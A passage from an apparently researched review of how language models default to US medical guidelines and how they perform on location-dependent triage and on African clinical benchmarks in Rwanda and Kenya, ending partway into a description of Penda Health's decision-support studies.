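| OpenAI o3 | US | 76.7% | 90.0% | 100.0% |
| OpenAI o3 | Other | 36.7% | 80.0% | 90.0% |
| Mistral Large | US | 80.0% | 83.3% | 93.3% |
| Mistral Large | Other | 30.0% | 63.3% | 80.0% |

When the prompt named no guideline, each model gave the American recommendation for 27 of the 30 patients. Translating the prompts into French lowered that number only slightly, to between 24 and 26.

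Naming a guideline had surprisingly little effect. The two guidelines for each patient conflict, so a model that ignored the instruction and gave the same answer for a patient both times could follow the named guideline in at most 30 of the 60 requests. DeepSeek followed it in 35, o3 in 34 and Mistral in 33. Naming the American guideline seems to have made o3 slightly worse at following it, since o3 gave the American recommendation for 23 patients when the guideline was named and 27 when it wasn't.

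The researchers chose only cases where guidelines conflict, so these results don't show that 70% of everyday scan advice is wrong outside the US. With 30 patients, each percentage also has a margin of error of roughly 15 points.

Specialized medical training didn't solve the problem either. MedGemma 1.5, a medical model that Google released in January 2026, followed 50.0% of the US guidelines and 3.3% of the others. This result is weak evidence about medical training, though, because the version tested is less than a hundredth the size of DeepSeek R1 and often gave advice that fit neither guideline.

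### A test with guidelines from nine countries and regions

Both studies are small. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (Tan, Dai and colleagues, 2026) presents a much larger test, CPGBench, built from 3,418 guidelines from nine countries and regions, WHO and a European medical society. One model extracted 32,155 recommendations from the guidelines, and another wrote a conversation between a patient and a doctor for each recommendation.

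In one task, the model being tested reads the whole conversation and has to identify the recommendation and the title of the guideline it comes from. In the other, the conversation stops just before the doctor gives the advice, and the model writes the next reply. The model isn't told to follow a guideline, so this task measures what it does by default.

The eight models identified 71% to 90% of the recommendations but gave the correct title for only 4% to 30%. Their own replies included the recommended advice in 22% to 63% of conversations. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored highest on both titles and advice.

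Tan and colleagues interpret this as a gap between knowing guidelines and applying them. That probably overstates how much the models know, because the recommendation is in the conversation in the first task, so a model could pick it out without having seen it before.

The scores for advice are also hard to interpret. A reply gets no credit if it leaves out the recommendation, even when a follow-up question is a sensible first step. But the grader once gave GPT-4o credit for mentioning immunotherapy in general when the guideline recommended one particular drug. GPT-4o's advice also matched some recommendations in guidelines published after its release, partly because new editions repeat old advice. So correct advice doesn't prove that a model has learned a given country's guideline.

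The titles are more useful for comparing countries. Most models did best on guidelines from the UK, the US and WHO. GPT-5 beat DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen models on most sources, but the Chinese models did better on guidelines from mainland China. Four models never gave a correct title for the European society's guidelines. Models seem to do best on the guidelines that appear most often in their training text, and these aren't always American.

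CPGBench has no national guidelines from Africa, South Asia or Latin America. The fairly good results for WHO guidelines are mildly encouraging for a clinic in Uganda, but a model can correctly name the WHO malaria guideline and still recommend the wrong tablets.

### Why the models followed US guidelines more often

The scan study gives little support for one possible explanation, that guidelines from outside the US are harder to apply. The patients were the same under both guidelines, and when given the full text, the models followed 80–90% of the non-US guidelines. The remaining gaps of 7 to 13 points could be due to chance.

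A model that tends to recommend too many tests could also appear to favor American guidelines. Bergamaschi and colleagues cite research in which models recommended more tests and referrals than the treating doctors did. If the American guideline in a pair calls for a scan more often, a model with this tendency will match it even without a bias toward US practice. ChatGPT also erred toward more testing when it recommended yearly screening for the 65-year-old. Bazerbachi and colleagues could check this explanation by reporting separate scores for the patients whose US guideline recommends less imaging.

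There is stronger evidence that the models had seen too little text about other countries' guidelines. Giving them the full text raised their scores by 50 to 57 points on non-US guidelines, compared with 7 to 23 points on US ones. DeepSeek is Chinese and Mistral is French, so the tilt toward US guidelines can't come only from American developers. Bazerbachi and colleagues also cite an analysis of 77 lung cancer guidelines, where 30.6% of citations were to US research and no other country reached 15%. A model could therefore learn American research even from other countries' guidelines. Outside medicine, *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) found that training data and model output both favor American English over British English.

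A model could also give the American rule despite having learned the French one. *Location Not Found* (2026) reported that models tended to give US answers to ambiguous questions outside medicine. The scan study can't distinguish this from missing knowledge, because the researchers didn't first ask each model what the French guideline recommends. Its percentages also don't show how many of the failures matched the American guideline.

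Supplying the guideline text can't by itself show whether models lack knowledge of the local rule or follow American practice out of habit, because the text could correct either problem. Bergamaschi and colleagues also gave Gemini models the wrong region's text, which lowered scores on both US and International cases below the level with no text. If the models had a strong habit of following American practice, the International text should have had little effect on the US cases. Most likely, models fall back on American practice mainly when they haven't learned the local rule.

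The newer Gemini models also had a much smaller gap between regions, 11 points compared with 40 to 57 for the three general models in the scan study. Improvements in the models may explain some of the difference, but the tests differ too much to say how much. For example, the International text that Bergamaschi and colleagues used draws partly on US guidelines, which makes the two sides of the comparison more alike.

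### Putting the guideline in the prompt

Attaching the guideline helped most in both studies. For the Gemini models, web search raised the International score by only 4.2 points, far less than the correct text did, because a search can also return American or outdated sources. The gain in the scan study may be slightly misleading because the researchers used the companies' APIs for the name-only prompts but the public chat websites for web search and PDFs. The same model can behave differently on the two.

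*A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues, 2026) made a cleaner comparison using the German guideline for oral cancer. Five models answered 50 questions with and without a system that finds relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. With the passages, accuracy rose by 0.64 on a five-point scale, and the share of answers with invented or false content fell from 42% to 4%. Accuracy improved most in the weaker models.

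These scores come from an automated grader that didn't know which answers had used the guideline. The human experts could tell 98.5% of the time, so their ratings were no longer blind. Many questions were also about the guideline's contents, including how strongly it recommends a treatment, so access to the text is especially helpful.

Adding guideline text can also help when the user doesn't know that guidelines disagree. *ARCagent* (2026) describes a question about graded exercise therapy, a program of gradually increasing activity for chronic fatigue syndrome. Without access to guidelines, xAI's Grok-4.20 treated it as an established approach and didn't mention that NICE had advised against it in 2021. A system that searched guideline texts found the relevant British and German passages.

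Models can follow a guideline less reliably when given the full text than when given only the relevant section. On their main set of US cases, Bergamaschi and colleagues found that Gemini 3.8 Flash followed the guidance 92.4% of the time with the full text and 96.2% with only the relevant section. In one case, a patient had back pain and a weak foot, which called for an immediate MRI. With the full text, the model usually delayed the scan because it applied the rule for uncomplicated back pain. The difference was larger for the small Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which scored 77.5% with the full text and 86.1% with the section. A clinic that can afford only a small model would therefore benefit most from short, relevant excerpts.

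Someone also has to choose the right guideline. When Gemini 3.8 Flash could pick up to five from a list of 354 titles, it included the right one in 97.3% of treatment cases, where the disease was usually known or suspected, but in only 56.1% of cases where it still had to work out the diagnosis. The feverish girl in the Ugandan village has no diagnosis yet, so it would probably be better to supply a general chart for sick children than a guideline for any one disease.

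The edition of the guideline also matters. On 630 cases where US guidance had recently changed, every Gemini model scored lower with the old edition than with no text. A clinic that gives a model its national malaria guideline and never updates it could eventually get worse advice than if it had given the model no guideline.

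## When the patient's location is not stated

Patients seldom name a guideline, and many don't mention where they live. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), an analysis of health conversations with chatbots, reports that people generally leave necessary details out of their first message, partly because they don't know which details matter. The language of the message may then be the only clue to the patient's location. Qi Han Wong tested how one model responds to that clue in *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*.

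### One headache in six languages

Wong's invented patient is 38 and has had a headache for two weeks that painkillers don't relieve, along with worsening blurred vision, morning nausea and occasional spots before the eyes. These symptoms could mean anything from a tension headache to dangerous pressure inside the skull. Wong gave Gemini 3.5 Flash the description in six languages, 30 times in each, and asked it to rate the severity from 1 to 10 and choose between the emergency room, a doctor's appointment and self-care. Wong then repeated the test with an added sentence, in the same language, that placed the patient in the United States.

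| Language | Average severity, no location | Emergency room, no location | Emergency room, US location |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 7.7 | 30.0% | 40.0% |
| Arabic | 8.0 | 30.0% | 90.0% |
| Chinese | 8.0 | 20.0% | 96.7% |
| Spanish | 7.8 | 13.3% | 70.0% |
| Hindi | 8.0 | 0.0% | 73.3% |
| Japanese | 8.0 | 0.0% | 46.7% |

When the patient's location was not stated, the model rated the symptoms about equally severe in every language but never recommended the emergency room in Hindi or Japanese. It recommended the emergency room 9 times out of 30 in English, compared with 0 out of 30 in Japanese. If the true rates in those two languages were equal, a gap this large would occur only about once in 500 tries. The Chinese and Spanish rates are too uncertain to distinguish from the others.

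A poor Japanese description could also have caused the gap. To check, Wong had the model translate the Japanese message into English and then assess the translation. It recommended the emergency room in 36.7% of runs, close to the rate for the original English, so the Japanese text evidently contained the same medical information.

### Did the model infer a country?

Wong's explanation is that the model infers a country from the language and then follows that country's usual route to care. The best evidence comes from English messages with a foreign location. When Wong placed the patient in Tokyo, the emergency room rate fell from 30% to 6.7%, and in Mumbai it fell to zero. These rates are close to those for Japanese and Hindi messages with no location. Stating a US location raised the rate by 47 to 77 percentage points in the other five languages but by only 10 in English, an increase that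 could be due to chance. A small effect in English is also what we would expect if the model already treated English speakers as Americans.

But the rates still differ by language when the prompt names the country. With a US location, the six rates range from 40% in English to 96.7% in Chinese, and they should be about the same if language matters only as a clue to the country. Either language also affects the advice in some other way, or the added sentence does more than supply a location. Perhaps the model treats a Chinese message from the US as coming from a traveler or recent immigrant with no regular doctor, for whom the emergency room is the quickest way to get a scan.

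Wong could test this by stating that the Japanese patient is in Japan and the Chinese patient is in China. If the model already inferred those countries, the rates should barely change. A large increase would suggest that any mention of a location changes the advice.

The model's written reasoning mentioned pressure in the skull and the need for an MRI but no country, so a user couldn't tell from it whether location had affected the advice.

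The experiment tested one model on one set of symptoms. The 30 runs used the same wording, so they measure how consistently the model answers that message, and another Hindi description might get a different result. No clinicians judged what the patient should do, so 0% could be dangerously low or 30% could be wastefully high. "Doctor's appointment" could mean one this afternoon or one next month. Wong collected an urgency rating that could have helped clarify this, but reported only the severity scores.

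The low rates are somewhat worrying. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared the same Gemini model's answers to respiratory questions with reference answers. The model's advice was not urgent enough in 9.3% of all responses and in 8 of the 50 high-risk ones.

The Mumbai result probably reflects custom more than resources. Mumbai has large, well-equipped hospitals, and nothing in the message suggested that the patient couldn't reach one. So even a model that guesses the country correctly can base its advice on how people there usually seek care, which may differ from what this patient needs or can get.

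### Language is a poor guide to place

Models rely on language as a clue to location partly because every message has one, while, as Bui and colleagues point out, a message often contains nothing about the health system or local guidelines. Japanese is a fairly good clue, since most people who write it live in Japan. But French is the official language of 29 countries, and *Location Not Found* reports that models' answers to French questions favored France and under-represented Haiti, Congo and Mali. In general, models more often gave answers that fit countries with more speakers of the language. They also tended to favor the United States. For example, one model answered a Spanish question about the emergency number with 911, which is wrong for Spain.

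English may be the least helpful clue for the clinics that matter most here. A nurse in Uganda may well write to a model in English, and her spelling wouldn't reveal that her clinic has no laboratory. Wong's results suggest that Gemini would treat her patient much like an American patient.

### Assume, infer, branch or ask

Suppose someone writes in English that a dog has bitten them and gives no location. The model could assume a default country and answer for it. It could infer the country from other clues, such as a price in rupees. It could give one answer for countries where dogs carry rabies and another for countries where they don't. Or it could ask where the bite happened. This is better than asking where the person lives, because a Londoner may have been bitten on a trip to India.

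Branching works well for the dog bite because there are only a few cases and the user knows which one applies, but it works badly for malaria tablets because each country chooses its own first-line combination. A mother also can't pick the right branch if the choice depends on whether local parasites have lost the gene for HRP2. *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (2026) describes current models as often giving a generic reply or a list of plausible answers with caveats. Its proposed system first works out which answers are plausible, then asks only the few questions that would distinguish between them.

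A question is worth asking when

q × L > D

Here q is the chance that the answer would change the advice, L is the harm that the change would prevent, and D is the harm from the delay, including the risk that the user gives up. Suppose one in five people who ask about a dog bite in English were bitten in a country with rabies. Some of them could die if they followed advice meant for England, so q × L is large. D is tiny because the question takes only a minute and the patient needs the vaccine that day, not that minute. For an ordinary cold, q is close to zero, so the model should answer without asking.

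In an emergency D can be very large, so advice that holds everywhere should come before any questions, as with the feverish child who has a convulsion. The dog-bite patient can answer the question while washing the wound.

This order helps only if the model recognizes the emergency. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health tool on 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 versions. They found that the tool recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of true emergencies.

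Some versions mentioned barriers to care. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that this had no significant effect on the recommended urgency, although the margins of error don't rule out an effect large enough to matter. It may be right for the urgency to stay the same, since a patient without a car is just as ill. But the plan for getting treatment should change, and an urgency rating doesn't measure whether it does.

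### How often models ask

Published tests mostly count questions of any kind, so they give only indirect evidence on whether models ask about location. In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) had 130 people in the US discuss their own health questions with two chatbots. In the conversations that participants shared, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, used with no special instructions, asked no question in 90.1% of first replies and a specific clarifying question in 8.0%. The other chatbot, which the researchers had trained to seek context, asked a clarifying question in 87.7% of first replies.

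Participants rated the second chatbot as more helpful and better tailored to them, but had no clear preference about which to use next time. The position of the questions also mattered. In an earlier round with long replies, only one participant directly answered the chatbot's questions, and another thought they were rhetorical. A question about the nearest clinic could easily go unanswered at the end of six paragraphs. The researchers didn't check whether the advice was medically better, and people in the US have the least to lose when a chatbot assumes the patient lives there.

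Newer models may ask more often. In OpenAI's June 2026 comparison, physicians also found fewer failures to seek needed context in GPT-5.5 Instant's replies than in older models' replies, but OpenAI again did not publish the rates.

Asking more questions doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions. Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, presented 50 synthetic patients to three models at four levels of detail: a quarter, half, three quarters and all of the facts. The models could make a diagnosis, ask for one more fact or hand the case to a clinician. At least two models chose different actions in 137 of the 200 situations. When given every fact, Qwen 3.8 27B still asked for more in half the cases, while Gemini 3.7 Flash made a diagnosis in 92%.

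Yang and Wu also compared giving Qwen the fact it requested with giving it one drawn at random. The requested fact seemed to make Qwen more willing to give a diagnosis, though the evidence is borderline, and it didn't reliably increase the number of correct diagnoses. The experiment tested diagnosis, and a missing country may be easier to ask about than a missing symptom. Handing over the case also had no downside in the experiment, whereas in the Ugandan village it could mean an eight-hour journey.

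### Using the location that a product already has

A chatbot may not need to ask which country the user is in. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT can estimate a user's country, state or city from their IP address. Users can also turn on device location sharing, which is off by default, and details saved from earlier conversations can influence searches. OpenAI describes these features mainly as a way to find local businesses, news and weather.

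In *Chatbots are struggling with suicide hotline numbers*, published in late 2025, Robert Hart described asking several chatbots for a crisis line while in London. ChatGPT and Gemini immediately gave British services, and the numbers changed to match when Hart used software to appear to be in another country. Claude, DeepSeek and Character.AI gave American lines, and some of the chatbots asked for a location only when they gave the wrong numbers. Experts told Hart that the chatbots should have asked for the location first, because a person in distress may give up after a useless answer.

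Claude could correctly identify Hart's location when asked, so it failed to use information it could get. Many smaller products also seem to default to the United States. Scienceline reported that Polish researchers tested 29 chatbots, most of them for mental health. One of the researchers explains in Wroclaw Medical University's *AI in Mental Health Crisis* that most of the chatbots gave US emergency numbers.

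The device may also be in a different place from the patient. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) found that 46% to 64% of real health conversations in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan were about the user's own health. Some of the rest concerned children or other people, who may live elsewhere. If a daughter in London asks about her mother in rural Uganda, using the device's location would make the answer worse. Private networks can also make a user appear to be in the wrong city or country. A model that relies on a detected location should state that location so the user can correct it.

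Sharing a location carries a privacy risk, especially alongside a medical question. ChatGPT may share a user's general location with outside search providers, though not their IP address. OpenAI doesn't store precise location separately, but the names of nearby places stay in the chat history until the user deletes them. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), an audit of about 180,000 ChatGPT conversations from four countries in the Global South, cites earlier findings that users there often reveal their local area, money troubles and stigmatized illnesses. A model needs some of these details to give useful local advice, but a village name and an HIV diagnosis could together identify someone.

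Collecting only as much detail as the advice requires can limit the loss of privacy. The country is enough to identify an emergency number or a first-line malaria drug. Advice that depends on the distance to a hospital requires more detail, but the mother can type "eight hours by road" without sharing her coordinates.

If a tool serves one clinic, the staff could supply most of this information once. Wong suggests putting the patient's country in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. A clinic could add its available tests and drugs, and the hospital that accepts its patients. Someone would have to update the list when the immunoglobulin ran out, but the nurse wouldn't have to describe her clinic for every patient.

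## Questions from health workers in Rwanda and Kenya

Many early medical tests for language models came from licensing exams in countries such as the United States and China. To test models on African medicine, Olatunji, Nimo and colleagues (2024) collected 15,275 questions in English for *AfriMed-QA*, about half of them from Nigeria. They told clinicians to use African sources and leave out anything written for the US licensing exam. About 4,000 of the questions are multiple-choice, and another 10,000 came from people who read a short scenario and wrote what they would ask a local doctor. In one scenario, a roommate has stomach pain and thinks it is an ulcer. The contributor asked which foods to avoid, and the human answer was spicy food and acidic fruit, such as oranges and tomatoes.

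GPT-4o, the best of the 30 models, answered 79.3% of the African expert exam questions correctly, compared with 88.1% of questions from the US exam. The African questions may be harder, so this gap isn't clear evidence that models know less about African medicine. Several smaller models did at least as well on the African questions as on the US ones. Models also did relatively well on questions that mentioned an African city or country, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they lacked local knowledge. GPT-4o scored 87% on Kenyan questions and 70% on South African ones, but all 54 South African questions were about children's medicine, a weak subject for most models.

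### What the AfriMed-QA ratings measured

People also rated written answers from 1 (the quality is completely absent) to 5 (it is clearly present), so 5 is the best score for correctness but 1 is the best for harm. Members of the public gave 16 models average scores of 1.2 to 1.9 for reflecting the African local context, but 3.9 to 4.5 for relevance.

Many of the questions may not have needed local content, so these scores don't necessarily show a serious failure to adapt. Good advice about food and ulcers, for example, could rightly score 1. In a different kind of rating, clinicians judged whether a question required African expertise. They said it did, at least to some degree, in about a fifth of their ratings of GPT-4o's multiple-choice answers. The model's average for correctness was 4.76 in those cases and 4.72 overall, so the need for local expertise didn't seem to make its answers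 less correct.

Clinicians' ratings also barely distinguished strong models from weak ones. Mistral 7B, a small open model, got about half of the expert exam questions right. Yet clinicians rated its short written answers 4.75 for correctness on a five-point scale, compared with 4.64 for GPT-4o's answers and 4.44 for answers written by people. Doctors can apparently rate a fluent answer highly even when it comes from a much weaker model. The later studies in Rwanda and Kenya also used five-point ratings.

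### Voice messages from Rwandan community health workers

Exam questions don't show what health workers would ask a model. Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, asked 101 community health workers in four Rwandan districts to record typical cases in Kinyarwanda, the national language, on a phone app. In each message, the worker described the patient, the background, their own assessment and what they did, then asked a question. Local nurses rejected 1,534 of the 7,143 messages, leaving 5,609. One in five of these (1,133) were about malaria, a far larger share than in the public tests that Rajkomar and colleagues examined.

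Messages were rejected if they lacked the information needed for a sound answer. This makes sense for a test with a single reply, but it removes many of the cases where the best reply is a question. The study therefore can't show whether a model would notice that a health worker had forgotten to give a child's age.

In an invented example of this format, a health worker describes a three-year-old girl who has had a fever for two days. Her malaria test is negative, she is drinking, and she takes 46 breaths a minute. The health worker has given her paracetamol and asks whether she must go to the health centre. A doctor might reply in two sentences that her breathing is fast, so she should be treated for pneumonia with amoxicillin, and that she should go to the health centre if she can't drink or her chest draws in. A model might give the same advice and add the dose, the full list of danger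 signs, when to see her again, and what to do if there is no amoxicillin.

The last addition could matter a lot in a village, but the list of danger signs may add little because the health worker probably already has one. According to *Assessing the potential utility of large language models* (2025), Rwandan community health workers have limited formal training and follow a national decision chart for common conditions. Good advice for them has to be limited to what they are allowed to do and can do with the supplies they carry. A model is probably most useful for cases the chart doesn't cover.

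Fourteen general practitioners and six senior nurses wrote the human answers. Six other Rwandan doctors then graded answers to 524 of the questions on 11 measures, again from 1 to 5. The measures covered medical accuracy, reasoning, missing and irrelevant content, possible harm, clarity and demographic bias. One measure was whether the answer took account of regional, cultural and resource-specific factors in Rwanda.

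All five models scored higher than the local clinicians. In English, Google's Gemini 2 Flash averaged 4.56, GPT-4o 4.53, OpenAI's o3-mini 4.49, DeepSeek R1 4.16 and the medical model Meditron-70B 3.99. Gemini led the general practitioners by an average of 0.83 points. Its smallest lead on any measure was 0.38, so it must have led by at least that much on local context.

For 105 of the graded questions, the doctors read everything in Kinyarwanda. Meditron's Kinyarwanda output was unusable. The other four models scored about 0.15 points lower than in English but still scored higher than the clinicians. These were different questions from the ones graded in English, so language may not explain the whole drop. Answers in Kinyarwanda also cost about a quarter more, because models split the language into more tokens, but each still cost less than half a cent, compared with the $5.43 per answer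 that the study paid a general practitioner.

### Nurses' questions in Kenya

Kenyan nurses have broader clinical duties than Rwandan community health workers. A nurse at a Kenyan dispensary or clinic examines and diagnoses patients, prescribes drugs and decides whom to refer, according to *Designing Trust*, a guide from PATH, a global health organization that worked on both studies. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) used 507 cases that such nurses wrote. These came from a larger set that 51 Kenyan doctors had answered by hand, taking about 10 to 15 minutes per case.

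The five models were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and MedGemma, and DeepSeek R1. MedGemma had some preparation for African medicine because Google used AfriMed-QA questions to help train it, according to Google's *AfriMed-QA* post (Asiedu, 2025). Six Kenyan family physicians with 10 to 16 years of experience graded the answers in pairs without knowing who or what had written them. On their scale, 5 is always the best score, even for harm and missing information.

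| Measure | Doctors | o3 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Includes the critical information | 2.58 | 4.68 | 2.10 |
| Agrees with medical guidelines | 2.86 | 4.72 | 1.86 |
| Understands and addresses the question | 2.99 | 4.74 | 1.75 |
| Considers regional, cultural and resource factors | 4.33 | 4.86 | 0.53 |

The doctors came much closer to o3 on local factors, where they trailed by 0.53 points, than on guidelines, where they trailed by 1.86. This is mostly because the doctors did well on local factors, and it does not show that local fit is o3's relative weakness. They scored 4.33 on a scale that stops at 5, so o3 could beat them by at most 0.67 points, and it gained 79% of that. On guidelines it gained 87% of a possible 2.14 points. The doctors evidently knew the conditions they were working in, even when they left out much of what the graders wanted.

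The paired physicians often disagreed. The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which in its simplest form is

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Mwaniki and colleagues used a weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily. Across the measures, it ranged from 0.07 to 0.55 for the doctors' answers and from −0.10 to 0.40 for the models' answers.

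These values are low partly because the scores were high. Suppose two graders each give a 5 to 90% of answers and a 4 to the rest, at random. They will agree 82% of the time, but their kappa will be 0. So the ratings can show that nearly all of the models' answers looked good to Kenyan physicians and still be a poor way to pick out the few bad answers or to rank o3 against MedGemma.

### What the Kenyan prompt told the models

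Each question followed a prompt that described the model as a professor of primary healthcare in Kenya receiving questions from nurses. The prompt included instructions to give guidance suited to a community nurse there and to use local guidelines where appropriate. The 4.86 for local factors therefore shows what o3 can do when told the country and the user's role, not what it would assume if a nurse typed the same question into an ordinary chatbot.

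That difference could be large, because in Wong's headache experiment Gemini seemed to answer English speakers as if they were Americans unless the message named another place. But if a clinic's software adds a prompt like the Kenyan one to every conversation, the study's result applies fairly well to the clinic's nurses.

The Rwandan study doesn't show how the models answer by default either. Rutunda and colleagues put the same prompt before every question and didn't test the questions without it. The questions in Kinyarwanda also strongly hinted at the country, whatever the prompt contained, because most people who write the language live in Rwanda.

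AfriMed-QA used one kind of prompt that only asked the model to answer the question and another that told it to act as an experienced hospital doctor in Africa. The exam scores by country came from the plain prompt, so they are closer to testing what models do by default. But an exam question usually contains the facts needed to answer it, so the model doesn't have to consider, for example, whether a village has a laboratory. Olatunji and colleagues don't specify which prompt produced the answers that the public rated between 1.2 and 1.9 for local context. If it was the plain one, the low scores would fit the idea that models seldom add local detail unless asked.

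The missing experiment would be fairly simple. Researchers could give the models the 507 Kenyan questions with no setting, then with only the country, and then with the full prompt, and have physicians grade all three sets of answers blind. GPT-4.1's answers to all 507 questions cost $3.86, but grading is expensive. At the $9.17 per answer that the Rwandan graders received, having two physicians grade every answer would cost about $9,300 per set. A sample of 100 questions on malaria, childbirth and referral, where the setting matters most, might be enough.

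The Kenyan scores on guidelines are compatible with the tests of brain and spine scans, even though naming a non-American guideline usually wasn't enough in those tests. Bazerbachi and colleagues chose only cases where national guidelines disagree, and a nurse's everyday questions probably include few of those. The Kenyan measure also covered agreement with established guidelines and evidence in general. An answer that followed British advice could have earned a 5 if the physician found it sound, so the score of 4.72 doesn't measure how well o3 knows Kenya's own guidelines.

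### Long answers and junior doctors

The doctors' answers in Kenya had a median length of 100 words, while the models' medians ranged from 377 words for DeepSeek R1 to 1,015 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The graders may have preferred longer answers. In Rwanda, Rutunda and colleagues noticed that graders seemed to favor the models' fuller and more structured replies. Mwaniki and colleagues respond that the extra length added little irrelevant content. On that measure, the doctors scored 4.28 and the models 4.25 to 4.35.

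*Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026) measured the preference for length directly in the Rwandan ratings. An answer one standard deviation longer had 1.20 times the odds of a higher rating, enough to raise an even chance to about 55%. The human graders also favored answers written by people, with an estimated odds ratio of 2.65, so a general preference for machine-written text is unlikely to explain the models' lead.

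If the Kenyan physicians had a similar preference for length, it could explain very little of their ratings. The doctors' answers had an 11% chance of being rated 4 or 5 for including the critical information, while every model's answers had more than a 90% chance. The odds differ by a factor of more than 70, and three standard deviations of extra length would account for a factor of only 1.7.

But a longer answer has room for more doses, warnings and alternative diagnoses, and the graders gave credit for them even though the nurse may not have needed them. The study asked the doctors to advise a nurse as they would at work, and a doctor who knows the nurse can set up a drip won't explain how. Mwaniki and colleagues acknowledge that the two tasks weren't equivalent and that some low scores may reflect sensible, practical advice. They also argue that nurses would consult a model only about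 difficult cases, where the detail is worth reading. But if a newborn isn't breathing, it is a long wait for a nurse to read 1,015 words, which takes about five minutes at 200 words a minute.

The graders could also have guessed which answers came from a model, because a well-organized answer of a thousand words looks different from a busy doctor's note. Mwaniki and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

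A more serious objection is that 27 of the 51 doctors had worked for less than a year. Mwaniki and colleagues reply that new doctors often supervise nurses in Kenya's public clinics. That is a good reply if the aim is to test whether a model gives better written advice than a nurse can get now, but it doesn't show that a model matches an experienced Kenyan doctor. The family physicians who did the grading could have provided that comparison by answering 50 of the cases themselves and grading one another's answers along with the models'.

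The study favored the doctors in one respect. The researchers removed 231 of the doctors' answers as incomplete or poor before the analysis, and later left out another 15 that didn't fit the nurse's question.

The six Rwandan graders had about as much clinical experience as the general practitioners whose answers they graded. Four had three years, one had four and one had five, while the general practitioners had two to five. The graders were also hospital doctors judging advice meant for villages. They could probably recognize advice that makes no sense in Rwanda, but a community health worker would know better whether advice could work at a patient's home.

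### Using models as graders

Paying doctors to grade every answer isn't practical once a tool is in daily use. Rwanda has about 60,000 community health workers. Rutunda and colleagues estimate that if each worker asked one question every working day, checking the answers would cost more than $13 million a year, even at a tenth of the rate they paid their graders.

Williams and colleagues therefore had five models rate the Rwandan answers on the 11 measures. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched the doctors' consensus on four measures, and the best combination of models matched it on five. GPT-5 was usually too harsh and Gemini 2.5 Pro too lenient. Length also raised some models' ratings much more than it raised the doctors'. For Gemini, one standard deviation of extra length multiplied the odds of a higher rating by 3.38.

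None of the models marked any of about 3,000 answers as demographically biased, although the Rwandan doctors sometimes did. The models' grading did not fail as completely on understanding of local context. Overall, the models were worse graders here than GPT-4.1 was in OpenAI's own check of HealthBench. The question format may explain some of the difference, since a grader has to know a Rwandan village to rate from 1 to 5 how well an answer fits it. Williams and colleagues gave the models no Rwandan guidelines or details of local disease, and suggest that adding them might help.

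### Whether the clinic had the drug

Neither study checked whether the drugs and tests recommended in the answers were in stock. Mwaniki and colleagues write in their introduction that correct advice isn't relevant to a rural clinic that lacks the drug, but they measured resource factors by asking a physician for an opinion after reading the answer. A physician who knows Kenya well can notice when an answer recommends a scanner to a dispensary, but can't know whether that dispensary has run out of amoxicillin.

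In the Indian survey of rabies treatment, most primary care facilities had no immunoglobulin, so a grader who knew the national recommendation could have given full marks to advice that those facilities couldn't follow.

Mwaniki and colleagues respond that a written case with one reply may favor models, because it leaves out the adjustments that clinicians make for missing drugs, patients' costs and heavy workloads. If so, the doctors could be better at fitting advice to local conditions than their score of 4.33 indicates, but measuring the difference would require studies with real patients. An easier check would be to return the answers to the nurses who wrote the cases. Each nurse could mark which of the recommended drugs and tests she could have provided that week and, if the answer was to refer, whether the patient could have paid for the journey.

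## Decision support tested in African clinics

Good written advice helps a patient only if a clinician reads it in time, acts on it and would otherwise have done something worse. Much of the African evidence on this comes from one company, Penda Health, which runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's internship and can diagnose and prescribe without a doctor.

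In February 2024 Penda added a tool called AI Consult to its electronic patient records. It sends the clinician's notes, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's GPT-4o and displays the model's comments. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reviewed advice from the first version. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without the second version. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, June 2026) reported a later randomized trial of nearly the same tool.

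| | Safety study | Quality study | Randomized trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | July–September 2024 | January–April 2025 | April–July 2025 |
| Tool | Version 1, on request | Version 2, automatic | Version 2, automatic |
| Clinics | 16 | 15 | 16 |
| Comparison | None | 57 clinicians with the tool, 49 without | 52 clinicians with the tool, 51 without |
| Size | 1,469 visits reviewed | Nearly 40,000 visits, 5,666 of them rated by physicians | 9,691 patients |

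The three results come from separate sets of visits, but they involve the same clinics, the same model and probably many of the same clinicians. This makes them much weaker evidence than three independent confirmations.

The trial also began four days after the quality study ended, with a new random assignment of clinicians. Some clinicians in the control group had therefore probably used version 2 earlier that year. Anything they learned from it would make the tool look less useful in the trial.

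### Advice at the click of a button

With version 1, clinicians clicked a button to get advice, which they did in 46.8% of visits during the safety study. For a sample of these visits, Kenyan doctors then compared the advice, the final notes and the notes from before the click.

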